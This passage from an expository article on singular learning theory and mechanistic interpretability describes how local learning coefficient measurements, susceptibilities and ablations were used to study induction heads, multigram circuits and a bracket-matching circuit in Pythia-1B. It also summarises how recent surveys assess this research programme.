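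In the data-refined version, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. The team therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by removing each head and looking at which of the network's predictions worsened most. For the head they expected to specialise in code, those examples did involve more punctuation and special characters.

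### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues found the new circuit while studying why a two-layer transformer, which at first behaves much like a one-layer one, starts to differ at around stage 3. They suspected that heads in different layers then begin to work together on complicated multigrams, and that this displaces simpler ones. To test this, they generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler multigrams, and estimated each head's coefficient on that text.

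Early in training, these coefficients resembled those for ordinary text. From about stage 3 they were lower, and those of the first-layer multigram heads were among the ones that dropped most. This was unexpected, because ablations had suggested that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. The team hypothesized that the heads had begun to forget simple multigrams and pass information to multigram heads in the second layer instead.

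Three interpretability methods supported it:

- **Ablation at two checkpoints.** At step 8,500, one first-layer head was responsible for a different set of multigrams. By the end of training, removing it harmed the matching of brackets, as did removing a particular head in the second layer.
- **Path patching.** The researchers changed what the first-layer multigram heads sent to that second-layer head and left their other outputs alone. Loss on nested brackets rose at the point in training where they had predicted the change of role. For unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.
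- **Composition scores.** These measure how far a later head reads the directions that an earlier head writes to. Scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads began to rise in stage 4, while scores between the multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

In this case SLT extended the circuit account and corrected one detail of it. Based on ablations, the circuit account had assigned the first-layer heads a single role throughout, and the refined LLC gave a reason to doubt that. The LLC couldn't show which heads exchanged information or what they used it for, and the choice of a one-layer transformer as the source of text came from earlier circuit research. The LLC suggested where to look for the change of role, but ablations at two checkpoints also showed it, so someone who compared those checkpoints might have found it without the LLC.

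A later method from the same group makes that search more systematic. Garrett Baker, Daniel Murfet and three colleagues introduced susceptibilities for language models in *Structural Inference* (2025). A susceptibility measures how a component responds when the data shift slightly, for example towards legal text. Suppose the shift adds a small multiple of ΔL to the loss. For each component, the researchers track φ, the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. The posterior average of φ then changes at a rate proportional to

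−Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones. The LLC's sampler can therefore estimate it without retraining the network. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the pattern of susceptibilities across components and kinds of text separated induction heads from multigram heads. This recovers known roles, so it's evidence that the method works more than a new finding about the network.

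### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training checkpoints, closes nested brackets. They first identified a circuit without using geometry, consisting of 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them). Deleting the directions in which the circuit stores the currently open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random directions left it at around 60%.

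They also proved that a component's λ is half the number of independent ways in which its weights can change the model's outputs, provided that number is the same throughout a small neighbourhood. This links the two theories because, under that condition, a sufficiently detailed account of what a component computes would determine its λ.

Measuring the coefficient was harder. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's modular-addition networks, the sampler had also reached weights that performed poorly.

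Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only weights that preserve the predictions. Among these weights the loss was close to quadratic, so the estimate depended on curvature in the same way as it did with Cullen and colleagues' sampler.

Such an estimate reflects the total curvature when the sampler's multiplier is small relative to its pull, and counts the directions that matter when the multiplier is relatively large. But the curvatures had no clear gap between large and small, so the count kept growing with the ratio of multiplier to pull instead of settling on a single number. Raising the ratio from 10,000 to a million multiplied the count by about 16.

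They then asked whether changes in geometry between neighbouring checkpoints matched changes in the effect of removing a component.

| Measure of geometry | Median correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Total curvature, all components | 0.51 |
| Count of directions, components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Count of directions, components in the circuit | 0.09 |

Much of the agreement behind the first correlation is a trend that all components share, since pairing each component's curvature with the typical effect across the whole model still gave 0.50. A third measure, based on scaling a component's output slightly, reached a correlation of 0.97, but that is close to comparing a weak ablation with a full one.

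The figure of 0.09 matters most for the toy models. As the circuit's components became more important, they mostly strengthened directions that already mattered, which hardly changes the count of such directions. The theoretical λ also hardly changes, because it ignores how steep a direction is. If the Fourier circuit in a grokking network also grows mainly by enlarging weights it already uses, the LLC could leave out much of that growth and mainly reflect the removal of the memorising solution.

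Redundant components are a problem for both methods. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them at once did far more damage than the separate removals added together. The sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with the summed effects of the separate removals (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight at once (0.03).

The study covers one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and ablation ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

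### How far the two groups engage

In their November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues treat developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations. They call the match between changes in the LLC and known developmental events the programme's "central empirical result", and describe how the refined LLC led to the multigram circuit. In their view, the refined LLC has an advantage over the usual scores for induction heads because those scores require the researcher to specify a type of head in advance.

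Their main criticism is that the evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers detect a transition after training and then match it to an event they already know about. They make the same criticism of progress measures taken from circuits. They also say that refined LLCs take a lot of compute and have been demonstrated only on toy models, although in the same month the Pythia study measured a closely related quantity in all 144 components. They take SLT seriously as a way to study training, but their section on grokking, the example that both groups share, leaves it out and explains grokking through the Fourier circuit and circuit efficiency.

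In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a closer partnership between interpretability and general theories of training. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their hoped-for theory, "learning mechanics", to physics. They think this theory could identify the variables that matter in a large model and put interpretability on firmer foundations. Tian's derivation of the Fourier waves from gradient descent is already an example of this partnership.

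SLT only partly fits this plan, because Simon and colleagues want a theory of how training proceeds, derived from first principles and tested by quantitative predictions, whereas SLT's theorems concern the Bayesian posterior. Their list of useful limits includes the contrast between lazy and rich training, which Kumar and colleagues used to explain grokking. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, which could include both the autoencoder and the modular-addition network.
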